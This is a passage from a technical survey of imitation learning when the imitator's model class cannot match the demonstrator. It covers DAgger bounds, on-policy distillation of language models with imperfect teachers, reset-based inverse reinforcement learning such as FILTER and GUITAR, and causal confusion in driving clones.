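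| Objective | Runs of the imitator during training | Further input from the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, as in behavior cloning | No | None |
| Reverse KL, exact | Yes | Probability of each action the imitator takes |
| Reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon, estimated with a classifier | Yes | None |
| Reward matching | Yes | None |
| Matching the imitator's action values | No | None |
| Matching the demonstrator's action values | Yes | The demonstrator's action in each state the imitator reaches |

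Running a half-trained imitator on a physical robot can be slow or dangerous. According to *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025), most imitation learning uses behavior cloning because minimizing reverse KL between the distributions of visited states requires such runs, even though that objective is closer to what engineers want.

### Richer policies and recent control experiments

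A richer model class can remove the conflict between objectives. If the model in the obstacle example could combine two bell curves, it could reproduce the driver's behavior exactly, and forward and reverse KL would lead to the same policy. Diffusion and flow-matching policies can represent several modes.

A policy may still fail to learn modes that it can represent. *IMLE Policy* (2025) tested this on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. At the center of the block's top edge, the demonstrators pushed left and right equally often, and near the ends most of them pushed toward the closer side. The paper reports that a diffusion policy favored one side near the ends and a flow-matching policy produced averaged paths, while the paper's own method kept all the modes, including the rare ones. This was a qualitative comparison by the method's developers, but it suggests that a flexible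 model class alone does not prevent averaging.

It is less clear how often the problem occurs in practice. According to *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), earlier work conjectured that important robot tasks have several modes. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) applied a diagnostic test to standard simulation benchmarks and found few situations in which the demonstrators' actions had several modes. Plain regression remained competitive on those benchmarks. *MARS Policy* (2026) proposes a policy that allows several modes only in the phases of a task that need them and otherwise behaves like a regression model. If most benchmarks contain few real choices between modes, they are a poor test of which direction of KL is safer when such a choice arises.

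Changing the objective doesn't help when the demonstrator acts on information that the recordings omit. In the tail-light example, the clone matches the recorded situations and actions exactly, so forward and reverse KL on those variables are both zero, and every critic function of them has the same average for clone and driver. The clone still earns only half the reward. A critic function that included the light would reveal the error, but *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) points out that the learner can't evaluate such a function without seeing the hidden information.

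## Asking the demonstrator to label the imitator's own states

An imitator that cannot match the demonstrator soon reaches situations that the recordings don't cover. One solution is to let the imitator act and then ask the demonstrator which action to take in the states the imitator reached. If the demonstrator can easily correct a mistake, the bound on the loss grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically. The error floor remains, and the answers help only if the imitator can act on them.

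### How DAgger works

The standard algorithm of this kind is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it as a loop:

1. Record the demonstrator performing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and save the states it reaches.
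3. Ask the demonstrator which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add these labeled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The demonstrator's answers serve only as training labels. During the run, the imitator carries out its own actions, including the wrong ones. In one variant, the demonstrator takes control for some steps, because early policies make many mistakes and reach states that later policies will avoid.

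Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track. A person supplied the correct steering for each game image. The model computed its steering as a weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image, so it almost certainly could not reproduce the person's steering exactly. Behavior cloning did not improve with more demonstration laps, because they were very similar and did not show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 images per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track.

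In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, while the model received only features of the screen. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the program always jumped well before reaching them and so never demonstrated how to get free. DAgger collected these stuck states, and the program labeled them with actions that let Mario escape. Mario then traveled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of roughly 4,250. Some of the remaining gap may be misspecification error, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other causes.

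### The bound and its error floor

Let e be the share of steps in the imitator's own runs at which the imitator and the demonstrator would act differently. As before, μ is the recoverability constant, the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the demonstrator then takes over.

Consider runs in which the imitator acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator acts for the rest. With t = 0 the demonstrator does everything, and with t = H the imitator does. Raising t by one changes who acts at a single step, in a state that the imitator has reached, and the demonstrator takes over right after it. The expected cost can rise only if the two would act differently at that step, and then by at most μ. Adding up all H changes gives

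regret ≤ μ · H · e

This bound has the same form as the one for matching the demonstrator's action values. The remaining problem is to make e small, which is harder than ordinary supervised learning because the states depend on the policy.

DAgger solves this by training on the pooled data from all rounds. For suitable losses, this strategy has a no-regret guarantee. It compares the average error rate of the successive policies, each in its own runs, with the error rate of the single policy that best fits all the collected states. The difference shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. At least one of the policies is no worse than the average, so for that policy

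regret ≤ μ · H · (lowest error rate in the class on the collected states + shrinking term)

The number of rounds required grows roughly in proportion to μH.

The lowest error rate in the class is the error floor expressed in another measure. It is zero if the demonstrator's policy is deterministic and belongs to the class. Otherwise it usually stays positive, however many labels the demonstrator provides. In the tail-light example, the driver's labels would still be split evenly across situations that look identical to the model.

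The choice of measure matters over long tasks. Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with a deterministic demonstrator at 1% of steps, independently. Over 100 steps, 63% of runs contain a disagreement, so the squared Hellinger distance between whole runs is 1.27 out of a possible 2. An agnostic guarantee with an approximation factor of 2 is then uninformative. If the error rate on the collected states is also 1%, DAgger's bound approaches 0.01 · 100 · μ = μ. If each mistake adds only 1 to the total loss, then μ = 1 and the bound approaches 1 out of a possible 100.

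The bound is much weaker when a mistake can't be corrected. Suppose a steering error on a wide road adds 1 to the loss at that step and at each of the four steps the driver needs to correct it. Then μ is 5, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 5. On a cliff road, where the same error adds 1 at every remaining step, μ is 100. If the imitator has a 1% chance of slipping at each step while still on the road, its expected loss is about 37. Labels for the states after the fall are useless, because no action changes the outcome. To reduce the expected loss to 5, the slip rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, and a misspecified model class may contain no policy that reliable.

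### What a learner restricted to the class cannot do

The no-regret guarantee of Ross and colleagues assumes a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss. The error rate for discrete actions doesn't have this shape. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, point out that when the policy class does not contain the demonstrator's policy, minimizing a convex loss instead of the error rate can select a very different policy.

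They also prove that no learner that chooses a policy from the class in each round can guarantee vanishing regret for the error rate itself. Their proof uses tasks in which every policy errs at nearly every step of its own runs, although some policy is right on at least half of the collected states.

This can happen on a forked road where the demonstrator turns left at the first of 100 steps. The class contains two policies, one that turns left and one that turns right. Each makes a mistake at every step on the road it takes but would drive perfectly on the other road.

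| Policy | Wrong steps in the demonstrator's runs | Wrong steps in its own runs |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left | 99 | 99 |
| Turns right | 1 | 100 |
| Picks one of the two at random at every step | 50 | 50 |

Behavior cloning selects the policy that turns right, because it makes only one mistake on the recordings. DAgger then collects states on the right road, where the other policy fits better, so it switches to that policy. The next run collects states on the left road, and DAgger switches back. Each policy makes at least 99 mistakes in its own runs.

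Li and Zhang's solution is to mix the policies, drawing a new one from the class at every step. In the example, this halves the number of mistakes. Drawing one policy at the start of each run would not help, because the car would then follow a single policy down the road where that policy fails. The impossibility result does not apply to the mixed policy, because that policy may lie outside the class.

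Their guarantees multiply the error floor by μH, compared with H² for behavior cloning, but the two floors are measured on different states. Here the floor is 0.01 on the demonstrator's states and about 0.5 on the states that the mixed policy visits. If each mistake adds 1 to the loss, the bounds are 100 for behavior cloning and 50 for mixing, which exactly match the losses in the table. Interaction helps here, but much less than one would expect from the coefficients alone.

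Comparing against the best policy for each round's states, rather than one policy for all the collected states, would give a smaller floor. However, Li and Zhang show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm in their framework can achieve this.

Their efficient algorithms also need a small set of states on which any two policies in the class differ at least once. Li and Zhang (2023) removed this condition in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*. Their newer algorithm works for any finite class, but it needs sample states that cover everywhere its policies might go. They also proposed Bootstrap-DAgger, a practical version that doesn't need these samples. It trains several policies on random resamples of the data and uses their average to collect the next states.

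The researchers tested the method on four simulated walking robots, with neural networks as demonstrators and, in one set of tests, smaller networks as imitators. In these misspecified tests, an ensemble of five policies learned faster than DAgger and behavior cloning and reached higher final rewards. On two of the robots, the researchers also trained a single policy on the ensemble's data, and it performed about as well as the ensemble. An ensemble trained on DAgger's data performed no better than DAgger. The benefit therefore came from asking the demonstrator to label more useful states, not from averaging the final policies.

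### Advice that the imitator cannot follow

More labels can also reinforce a bad choice. Li and Zhang describe a skier who learns from an expert on a fast, difficult slope. The expert's run has a total cost of 0. The skier's policy class contains two policies. One takes an easy slope and has a total cost of 1. The other enters the fast slope as the expert does but fails at the second step, and its 100-step run has a total cost of 99.

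The two policies differ only in their first action, where the second matches the expert. The second policy therefore has the lower error rate on any set of collected states, so DAgger selects it. The bound still holds, but with a recoverability constant of about 99, it gives almost no protection.

More detailed labels don't solve this problem. Suppose the expert also reports the loss that would follow each action if the expert completed the run. Entering the fast slope still looks harmless, because the expert can ski it. Li and Zhang prove that every method with vanishing regret on either kind of label converges to the worse policy. A demonstrator that is easier to imitate could help, as in the CARLA driving experiment, where a more cautious program produced a better imitator.

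Language models show a similar pattern. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which stronger teacher models did not always produce better students. One of these studies found that the benefit depended on whether the teacher and student reasoned in compatible ways.

### Learning values instead of actions

Some of a demonstrator's choices are hard to imitate but don't matter. For example, a driver may choose between two equally good lanes out of habit. A model that cannot predict the habit can still learn that both lanes have the same value. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* uses this idea in an algorithm called OVI. OVI needs a model class that can represent the demonstrator's action values, but the class need not contain the demonstrator's policy.

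OVI queries the demonstrator for actions in the states the learner visits during its own runs, and never observes rewards. It is a form of moment matching that uses the demonstrator's action values. It learns the policy for each step in order, because the states at a step depend only on the policies for earlier steps. The barrier for step-by-step learning concerns the distance between whole runs, while OVI is designed to match only the demonstrator's reward.

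This advantage requires interaction. If a learner has only recordings and assumes only that it can represent the action values, the number of recordings it needs must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy class. Some popular value-based methods can fail even with unlimited recordings.

OVI's guarantee requires many queries. With total reward at most 1, the number in the bound grows with H⁵ and with the inverse fourth power of the allowed loss. For 20 steps and a loss of 0.1, that is about 3 × 10¹⁰ queries before counting the size of the value class. But in control experiments with only ten rounds of queries, OVI outperformed behavior cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

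OVI would not help in the tail-light example. The value of accelerating depends on the light, so a model whose input omits the light cannot represent the action values either.

### On-policy distillation with imperfect teachers

In on-policy distillation, a student language model generates text and a teacher model scores each token. This resembles DAgger, except that the teacher can provide exact probabilities. Most implementations minimize reverse KL. The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning on teacher-generated text, which is behavior cloning.

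Sriraman and colleagues showed that learning from recordings of a noisy demonstrator has an exponential disadvantage, and they explain why interaction avoids it. In a recording, a noisy action affects everything that follows. With interaction, an imitator that acts well by itself can reach step 100 without noise and ask the demonstrator what to do there. If 5% of the demonstrator's actions are noisy, the answer comes from the good policy with probability 95%, no matter how late the step is.

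They derive a variant of on-policy distillation in which the student always generates its most probable token during training, as it would when deployed. Standard on-policy distillation samples tokens at random. In one test, small transformers added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote out the intermediate results. The noisy teacher had a 20% chance of an error at each token, and after the first error it produced only random tokens.

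With this teacher, the new variant reached perfect accuracy, while behavior cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. This is probably because randomly sampled text contains more errors, and this teacher gives no useful feedback after an error. With an accurate teacher, behavior cloning learned fastest.

The theory assumes that the student's model class contains the noise-free policy. A second test, on grade-school math problems, probably violated this assumption, because the teacher had a billion parameters and the student had 270 million. With the teacher's normal output, which was correct on about 60% of problems, all the on-policy methods clearly outperformed training on teacher text. When the researchers made the teacher's output so random that it solved no problems, only the reverse-KL version of their variant still worked.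 The test shows that interaction can help a smaller student, but it doesn't separate the benefit due to misspecification from the benefit due to the teacher's mistakes.

### Teachers that continue the student's errors

A teacher can correct a student only if the teacher's predictions remain useful after the student's mistake. Di and colleagues cite a study in which the teacher's guidance became less effective as the student's text grew longer. Training became unstable at late tokens first, and the instability then spread to earlier ones. In another study they cite, the teacher's feedback sometimes reinforced repetitive or meaningless text, possibly because a language model predicts how a text will continue. After three repetitions of a sentence, a fourth may be the most probable continuation.

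*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes how this can limit the length of text a student learns to write. Beyond some position, the teacher's feedback is too weak to improve the student, so errors there persist. They move the text even further from what is familiar to the teacher, which can shorten the useful range in the next round of training. The paper reports that feedback quality stays high at first, then drops, and that the drop becomes sharper as training continues.

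A teacher that cannot return to a correct solution after the student's error has poor recoverability, in the terms of the DAgger bound. With such a teacher, one wrong token can make the whole answer wrong.

Combining several teachers can also make the imitator favor a mistake that every teacher considers unlikely. Di and colleagues show that minimizing the average reverse KL to several teachers leads to a normalized geometric mean of their distributions over complete texts. Suppose two teachers each give the correct first token a probability of 90%. After that token, they choose between two equally good words at each of 100 steps. One teacher gives each word a probability of 50%, and the other gives the first word 80%. After the wrong first token, the two teachers agree exactly. The geometric mean shrinks the probability of texts on which the teachers differ, so the combined distribution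 gives the wrong first token a probability of about 96%.

Small disagreements about wording then multiply over the 100 steps. They reduce the total weight of all texts that start correctly by a factor of about 190, so the combined policy starts with the correct token only 4% of the time. Forward KL would give an ordinary average of the teachers, which keeps the probability of a correct first token at 90%. The problem can also arise with a single teacher if training keeps the student close to its original policy, because that policy then acts as a second teacher.

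It is also unclear how much on-policy distillation depends on correct feedback. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) separated the student's texts into those with and without noisy teacher signals. Students trained only on the noisy texts improved about as fast as students trained on all the texts. The paper suggests that some of the improvement may not come from matching the teacher. But a text with some noisy signals may also contain many useful ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the teacher is unnecessary.

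### When the labeler is a person

A teacher model can score millions of tokens, but a person has to label each state. In the kart experiment, 15 rounds produced about 15,000 images, or 50 minutes of driving at the game's rate of five steps per second. If a person needed two seconds per image, labeling them would take more than eight hours.

The number of rounds also matters, because the person must wait while engineers retrain and rerun the model. One of Li and Zhang's 2022 algorithms reduces the number of rounds while keeping the number of labels at the same order. For a 100-step task with μ = 5 and an allowed estimation error of 1, their rates give about 250,000 labels and 50,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their simpler algorithm needs one round per label. A similar calculation for behavior cloning gives about 100 million labels, although people can produce these by performing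 the task.

A tired labeler makes more mistakes, and how many the learner can tolerate depends on whether the same mistake keeps recurring. Sriraman and colleagues give a horizon-independent guarantee for a deterministic demonstrator with an unknown noise rate η. It requires η(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is the largest share of the noise that can fall on any one action. If the mistakes are spread over many actions, ρ is small and the learner can tolerate a high noise rate. If a tired person keeps giving the same wrong answer, ρ is close to 1 and the noise rate must stay below about 50%. In that case, raising the noise rate from 5% to 40% multiplies the number of rounds in the bound by about 20.

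These results assume that the policy class contains the demonstrator's noise-free policy. If it does not, the learner may be unable to distinguish a demonstrator's mistake from a correct action that the model cannot fit.

The imitator may also reach states that the demonstrator has never experienced. A careful driver, for example, may never have been in a sideways skid and would have to guess what to do. Letting the demonstrator take control part of the time keeps the runs closer to familiar states. In the Mario experiment, this increased the average distance from 2,980 to 3,030, perhaps because Mario spent less time stuck in one place. But if the demonstrator keeps too much control, the data again lack the states that the imitator reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues found that learning was much slower when the demonstrator's share of control declined slowly.

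Recoverability therefore depends on the demonstrator as well as the task. If the driver doesn't know how to stop a skid, μ is high even when a rally driver could recover easily. The imitator may then learn the wrong reaction from the driver's labels, and a low error rate on those labels would not make the car safer.

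## Resetting to demonstrated states and searching locally

An imitator can learn from its own runs without anyone labeling the states it reaches, provided it has a reward to improve on. In inverse reinforcement learning, this reward comes from a critic that compares the demonstrator's behavior with the imitator's. Finding a policy that earns this reward can take exponentially many runs, but far fewer if the runs start in states from the recorded demonstrations. But an imitator that cannot match the demonstrator may be unable to reach those states or to continue from them as the demonstrator would.

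### Why starting from demonstrated states saves exploration

Inverse reinforcement learning is the reward-matching game described earlier, played in rounds. In each round, the critic picks a reward that separates the imitator from the demonstrator, and the imitator then uses reinforcement learning (trial and error) to earn more of that reward.

The imitator's part requires the most interaction with the environment. In the earlier example with 20 steps and four actions per step, suppose that only one of the trillion possible sequences earns any reward. An imitator that always starts at the beginning may have to try a large share of them, and then search again whenever the critic changes the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that in the worst case the number of interactions grows exponentially with the horizon,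 H, even if the imitator only has to earn half of the best possible reward.

One solution is to start the imitator in states from the recordings and work backward. The imitator first tries each of the four actions in a demonstrated state at step 20 and keeps the best one. It then starts at step 19, tries four actions there, and finishes each run with the action it learned for step 20. Working back through step 1 takes only 80 trials.

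Unlike behavior cloning, this search can account for the imitator's own later mistakes. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a three-row track where the agent earns reward for staying in the top two rows and the demonstrator always stays in the middle one. Suppose the imitator has a 10% chance of dropping one row at step 2 and goes straight afterwards. A clone copies the demonstrator by going straight at step 1, so it loses an average of 9.9 units of reward over 100 steps. An imitator that searches backward learns to move up at step 1, because its practice runs include the later drop, and it loses no reward.

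But resetting to demonstrated states teaches the imitator good actions only in those states. An early mistake can lead to states where it has never practiced, so the worst-case regret again grows with H². The practical algorithm, FILTER, therefore starts some runs in demonstrated states and others at the normal starting point. Its regret bound is the smaller of a quadratic term, based on the error in demonstrated states, and a linear term, based on the error in full runs. Swamy and colleagues could not prove that mixing the two kinds of run makes either error small.

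Experiments tested FILTER on simulated walking robots and large mazes, with 10 training runs per method. On four of the five tasks, it found good policies faster than the same kind of algorithm with normal starts. Starting every episode in a demonstrated state worked best in the mazes, where exploration is hardest. For walking, starting only half of the episodes that way worked better, perhaps because the robot also had to learn to accelerate from a standstill.

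### When demonstrated states mislead the imitator

The analysis of FILTER assumes that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. When it does not, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe two ways in which demonstrated states can mislead an imitator. The imitator may be unable to reach them, like a humanoid robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get that far. It may also be unable to complete the task from them. For example, a robot may bring a peg close to a hole but fail to insert it because it lacks a sense of touch.

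Practice in demonstrated states can also make the imitator choose the wrong route. Suppose the demonstrator crosses a river on a narrow beam in ten steps. The imitator has worse balance and falls with probability 10% at each step, so it gets across in about 35% of attempts. It could learn to follow a wide detour perfectly, which has ten turns, each to the left or right. But if all practice runs start on the beam or at the fork before it, the imitator never learns the turns. It guesses at each one and gets across by the detour about once in a thousand attempts, so the search selects the beam. If some runs started along the detour, the imitator could learn the turns one at a time and would then choose the detour at the fork.

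### GUITAR step by step

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose an algorithm called GUITAR (Guiding Imitators with Arbitrary Resets), which allows runs to start in states from other sources as well. Its inputs are the demonstrations, a reset distribution (the set of states in which practice runs start), a policy class and a class of possible rewards. It begins with any policy from the class and repeats the first three steps below:

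1. For each possible reward, compute the gap between its average in the demonstrations and its average in the imitator's runs.
2. Choose a reward with a large gap for the latest policy, but change the previous reward only gradually.
3. Train a new policy on this reward by working backward from step H to step 1. At each step, start the imitator in reset states for that step and choose the rule from the class with the highest average advantage. An action's advantage is the total reward expected after taking it, minus the total expected from following the current policy.
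4. After the last round, return the policy with the lowest validation error.

If the reset distribution contains only demonstrated states, this is close to the backward search of Swamy and colleagues. In their experiments, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues replaced the backward search with standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, so the theorem does not cover those runs exactly.

### Policy completeness error

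The theorem for GUITAR measures misspecification by how much reward the class can gain, not by how closely it can copy actions. For a policy π, a reward r and states s from the demonstrator's runs, the policy completeness error is

average over s of max_a A(s, a) − max_{π′ in class} average over s of A(s, π′(s))

Here A is the advantage over π under the reward r. The first term is the average gain from choosing the best action separately in each state. The second term is the largest average gain that a single policy from the class can achieve. Because both the policy and the reward change during training, the theorem uses ε_Π, the largest value of this difference over all policies and rewards in their classes.

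In the tail-light example, the completeness error for the true reward is 0.5, the same as the clone's loss, because no policy in the class observes the light. If the demonstrator chooses between two equally good lanes out of habit, a class that cannot reproduce the habit still has zero completeness error for a reward that treats the lanes equally.

The error can be positive even when the class contains the demonstrator's policy, because the critic's reward may favor actions that no policy in the class takes. The bound can then be much larger than the actual loss.

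### The regret bound

With unlimited demonstrations and a reward of at most 1 per step, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ H · ε_Π + H² · ε + H · √(ln|R| / n)

ε is the error of the policy search, |R| is the number of possible rewards, and n is the number of rounds. The bound applies to a policy that picks one of the n learned policies at random for each run, and it assumes the true reward is one of the possible rewards.

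The proof starts from the rewards the critic chose. Because the critic changes its reward gradually by a no-regret rule, the average gap under those rewards is almost as large as under the best fixed reward, and therefore almost as large as under the true one. This shortfall relative to the best fixed reward gives the last term. For each chosen reward, the gap in total reward equals the sum, over the H steps, of the demonstrator's average advantage over the imitator in demonstrated states. The demonstrator cannot do better than the best action in each state, and the best policy in the class falls short of that by at most ε_Π per step. The backward search ensures that no policy in the class has an average advantage of more than Hε at any step. Adding these errors over H steps gives the other two terms.

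For example, with 100 steps, a completeness error of 0.05, a search error of 0.0001, a million possible rewards and 10,000 rounds, the three terms are 5, 1 and 3.7. The imitator therefore loses at most 9.7 of a possible 100. More rounds reduce the last term and a more accurate search reduces the second, but neither affects the first.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that a search error of 1/H makes the second term linear in H. But the term then equals H, the most reward a run can yield, so a useful guarantee needs a much smaller error. The first term grows linearly only if ε_Π stays bounded as tasks get longer, and it is informative only if ε_Π is below 1. In general, ε_Π can be as large as H, which would make the first term H².

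The completeness error can grow with the length of the task. Suppose an imitator on a cliff road earns 1 for each step it stays on the road and nothing after a fall, and every policy in the class has at least a 0.1% chance of falling at each step. For this reward and a policy with a 0.1% chance, the completeness error is 0.049 over 100 steps and 0.094 over 200. Multiplying by the number of steps, H, gives the expected losses, 4.9 and 18.8. Doubling the length of the task therefore almost quadruples the loss, although the bound appears linear in H.

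Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores whether a policy can recover from mistakes. On cliff-like problems, no policy can recover after a single mistake, but the completeness error ε_Π does not capture this. One reason is that ε_Π is a worst case over the policies in the class. If one policy never returns to the road after a slip, an ordinary road can have the same completeness error as a cliff, even if other policies recover easily. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also leave open whether the demonstrator's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty when the imitator cannot copy the demonstrator.

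### Why some structure is necessary

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues justify their completeness condition with the lower bound mentioned earlier, which holds even for learners that can query a simulator or the demonstrator's action values. It comes from Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*

In a 30-step version of the construction, the first 28 steps lead through a tree with two choices at each fork. One secret sequence of choices leads to a special state, where one of the two actions earns a reward of 1. From every other state at step 29, both actions lead to a room chosen at random from about a billion. In each room, one of two actions earns a reward of 1, and the correct action follows no pattern across rooms.

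The demonstrator always answers correctly and earns 1. The policy class contains about 537 million policies, each of which makes a fixed sequence of choices in the first 29 steps and always takes the same action in the rooms. One policy follows the secret sequence and also earns 1, while almost all the others earn about 0.5.

To get within 1/4 of the best reward, the learner must either find the secret sequence or learn the correct actions for a large share of the rooms. The demonstrator's values don't help in the first 28 steps, because every action in those steps can still lead to a reward of 1. The learner therefore needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the policy class. If the class contained the demonstrator's policy, a known algorithm would need only about 1.4 million runs and the same number of queries, ignoring constants and allowing a 1% chance of failure.

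In this example, the best policy in the class earns as much as the demonstrator, so the only difficulty is finding it. Jia and colleagues only sketch the proof, as does *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which restates the result. The bound shows that no method can be efficient on every misspecified task, but ordinary tasks may be easier.

GUITAR's guarantee is consistent with the lower bound because it is weak on this task. In the rooms, the best action always earns 1, but a policy that always takes the same action earns about 0.5. The term H · ε_Π is therefore at least about 0.5, which is what the learner would lose by guessing.

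Good reset states alone are not enough either. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the backward search that GUITAR uses. The search has its standard guarantee under policy completeness. If the class merely contains an optimal policy, the paper's bounds grow exponentially with the horizon, even under stronger conditions on the reset states, and a matching lower bound shows that this growth can occur. Other structure can also help. For tasks in which the value of a state is a weighted sum of d known features, Jia and colleagues cite a result from *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) that the number of resets and questions to the demonstrator grows only polynomially with d.

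### Experiments with unreachable states and different bodies

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compared three inverse reinforcement learning methods that differed only in where practice runs started. One used the normal starting point, FILTER used demonstrated states, and GUITAR used states from the best policy the imitator could achieve. They also trained one clone on the demonstrations and another on the demonstrations plus GUITAR's extra data.

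In the maze tests, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant had to walk through a U-shaped maze. In one version, a barrier blocked the demonstrator's corridor, so the imitator had to take another and could earn at most 0.9 instead of 1. In the other version, each run ended after 50 steps, before the imitator could reach the second half of the maze.

In a third set of tests, the imitator's body differed from the demonstrator's. The researchers enlarged the Ant's leg segments by 38% and shifted its joint ranges by 10 degrees. They also changed a simulated humanoid, for example by enlarging its right thigh by 50%. FILTER could not run in these tests because the demonstrator's poses did not fit the altered bodies.

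| Mismatch | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier in the maze | 10 | Only GUITAR solved the maze among the interactive methods |
| Time limit in the maze | 5 | GUITAR learned faster than FILTER |
| Altered body | 5 | GUITAR learned faster than the method with normal starts |

The clones did poorly throughout. The results support the claim that practice should start in states the imitator can reach. But the best achievable policy is normally unknown, and GUITAR would be unnecessary if it were known. For the barrier test, the researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning in the imitator's own maze and took 100,000 steps from its runs. They did not report results for a clone trained only on those steps, though such a clone might have solved the maze without further search.

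In practice, engineers might use recordings of the robot's undirected play or poor attempts at the task. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give a strict condition under which such offline data help, based on the largest ratio between how often the best achievable policy visits a state and how often that state occurs in the offline data. With a million policies, a million rewards, 100 demonstrated steps and 10,000 offline steps, their finite-sample bound improves with the extra data only if this ratio is below about 1.5, ignoring constants. A state that makes up 3% of the best policy's steps would then have to make up at least 2% of the offline data. The bound for the best achievable policy also has a term for the distance between that policy's states and the demonstrator's, which offline data cannot reduce.

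The team tested worse data but did not alter the robots' bodies. They had the demonstrator's policy take random actions 5% or 25% of the time and gave the imitators less than one full demonstration. They also assumed that the robot could not be placed in a chosen state, so a cloned policy acted for a random number of steps before the imitator took over. This helped when the clone performed well but did not visibly help the humanoid, whose clone performed poorly.

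Another experiment, in large mazes without added misspecification, suggests that the reset states may not need to cover every state a good policy visits. Resetting to states from short recordings worked about as well as resetting to states from the full dataset, while resetting to states from long recordings failed. The states in the short recordings were more concentrated near the goals, but the researchers leave a full explanation to future work.

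### Where resets are possible

Most simulators can start a run in any state, but Swamy and colleagues note that it is unclear how to do this in the real world. A robot arm can return to a recorded position, but someone would also have to restore every object it had moved. A car cannot safely start a practice run halfway through a skid.

Resets are easy for text, since a language model can start from any prefix of a human-written text. Under misspecification, however, the model might never produce that prefix on its own. For example, it may learn to finish a proof from the middle but still be unable to find the first half.

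Other methods reduce exploration without resets. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes low value estimates for states outside the demonstrations, so that the imitator doesn't waste runs on them. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds demonstrated steps to the imitator's training data and uses the demonstrator's next action to estimate a state's value. Both could fail for the same reason as resets to demonstrated states. Low estimates could keep the imitator off the detour in the river example, and the demonstrator's next action could make the beam seem safer than it is for the imitator.

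### Searching while acting

An imitator can also search during deployment, starting from whatever state it is in. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025), a robot first learns a diffusion policy by behavior cloning. It then uses the demonstrations and its own runs to learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and a reward model, which scores how closely those results resemble the demonstrations.

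At each step, the diffusion policy proposes a plan of eight actions. The SAILOR algorithm tries many small changes to the plan in the world model, scores the predicted results and shifts the search toward the changes that score best. The robot carries out the first action of the corrected plan and then plans again. During training, SAILOR periodically retrains the diffusion policy on the corrected actions, so it needs less correction later. This resembles DAgger, except that the search, rather than a person, provides the labels.

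Across 12 simulated manipulation tasks, SAILOR consistently outperformed diffusion policies trained on the same demonstrations. Giving the diffusion policies five to ten times as many demonstrations did not close the gap. More demonstrations should mainly reduce finite-sample error, so the remaining gap suggests that other errors also mattered. Jain and colleagues list misspecification as one reason clones make mistakes, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from those of the other causes.

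SAILOR does not need to place the robot in demonstrated states, but it does need practice runs. Its world model is accurate only near states that the robot or the demonstrator has visited. Text generation needs no world model, so a language model can generate several complete answers and use a reward model to choose the best one.

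## How far models of people are off, and what that does over long tasks

The theorems describe how an imitator's error grows with the length of a task, but not how large that error is when the demonstrators are people. Models of chess players and of chatbot users still differ measurably from the people they imitate. Over a long task, the effect of that difference depends largely on whether the imitator can recover from its mistakes. Recovery is especially hard when people act on information the imitator lacks, because it can then treat its own mistakes as evidence of what the person knew.

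### Copying the previous action

A clone can keep repeating its previous action even when its input contains everything it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving model whose camera also shows the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The same network drives well if engineers hide the dashboard.

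Suppose the driver brakes for 50 steps in every 1,000, all in one stretch. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only at the steps where braking starts and ends, so its accuracy is 99.8%. A policy that bases its actions on the road ahead and is wrong at 1% of steps is less accurate, but it can start braking by itself, which the first policy never does.

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the model's input in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. Models with this extra input predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but they needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as models without it, or never earned it. In Pong, the model played worse even though the extra input improved its predictions. The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. Giving the model the car's past positions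 improved its predictions on held-out recordings, but the average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5.

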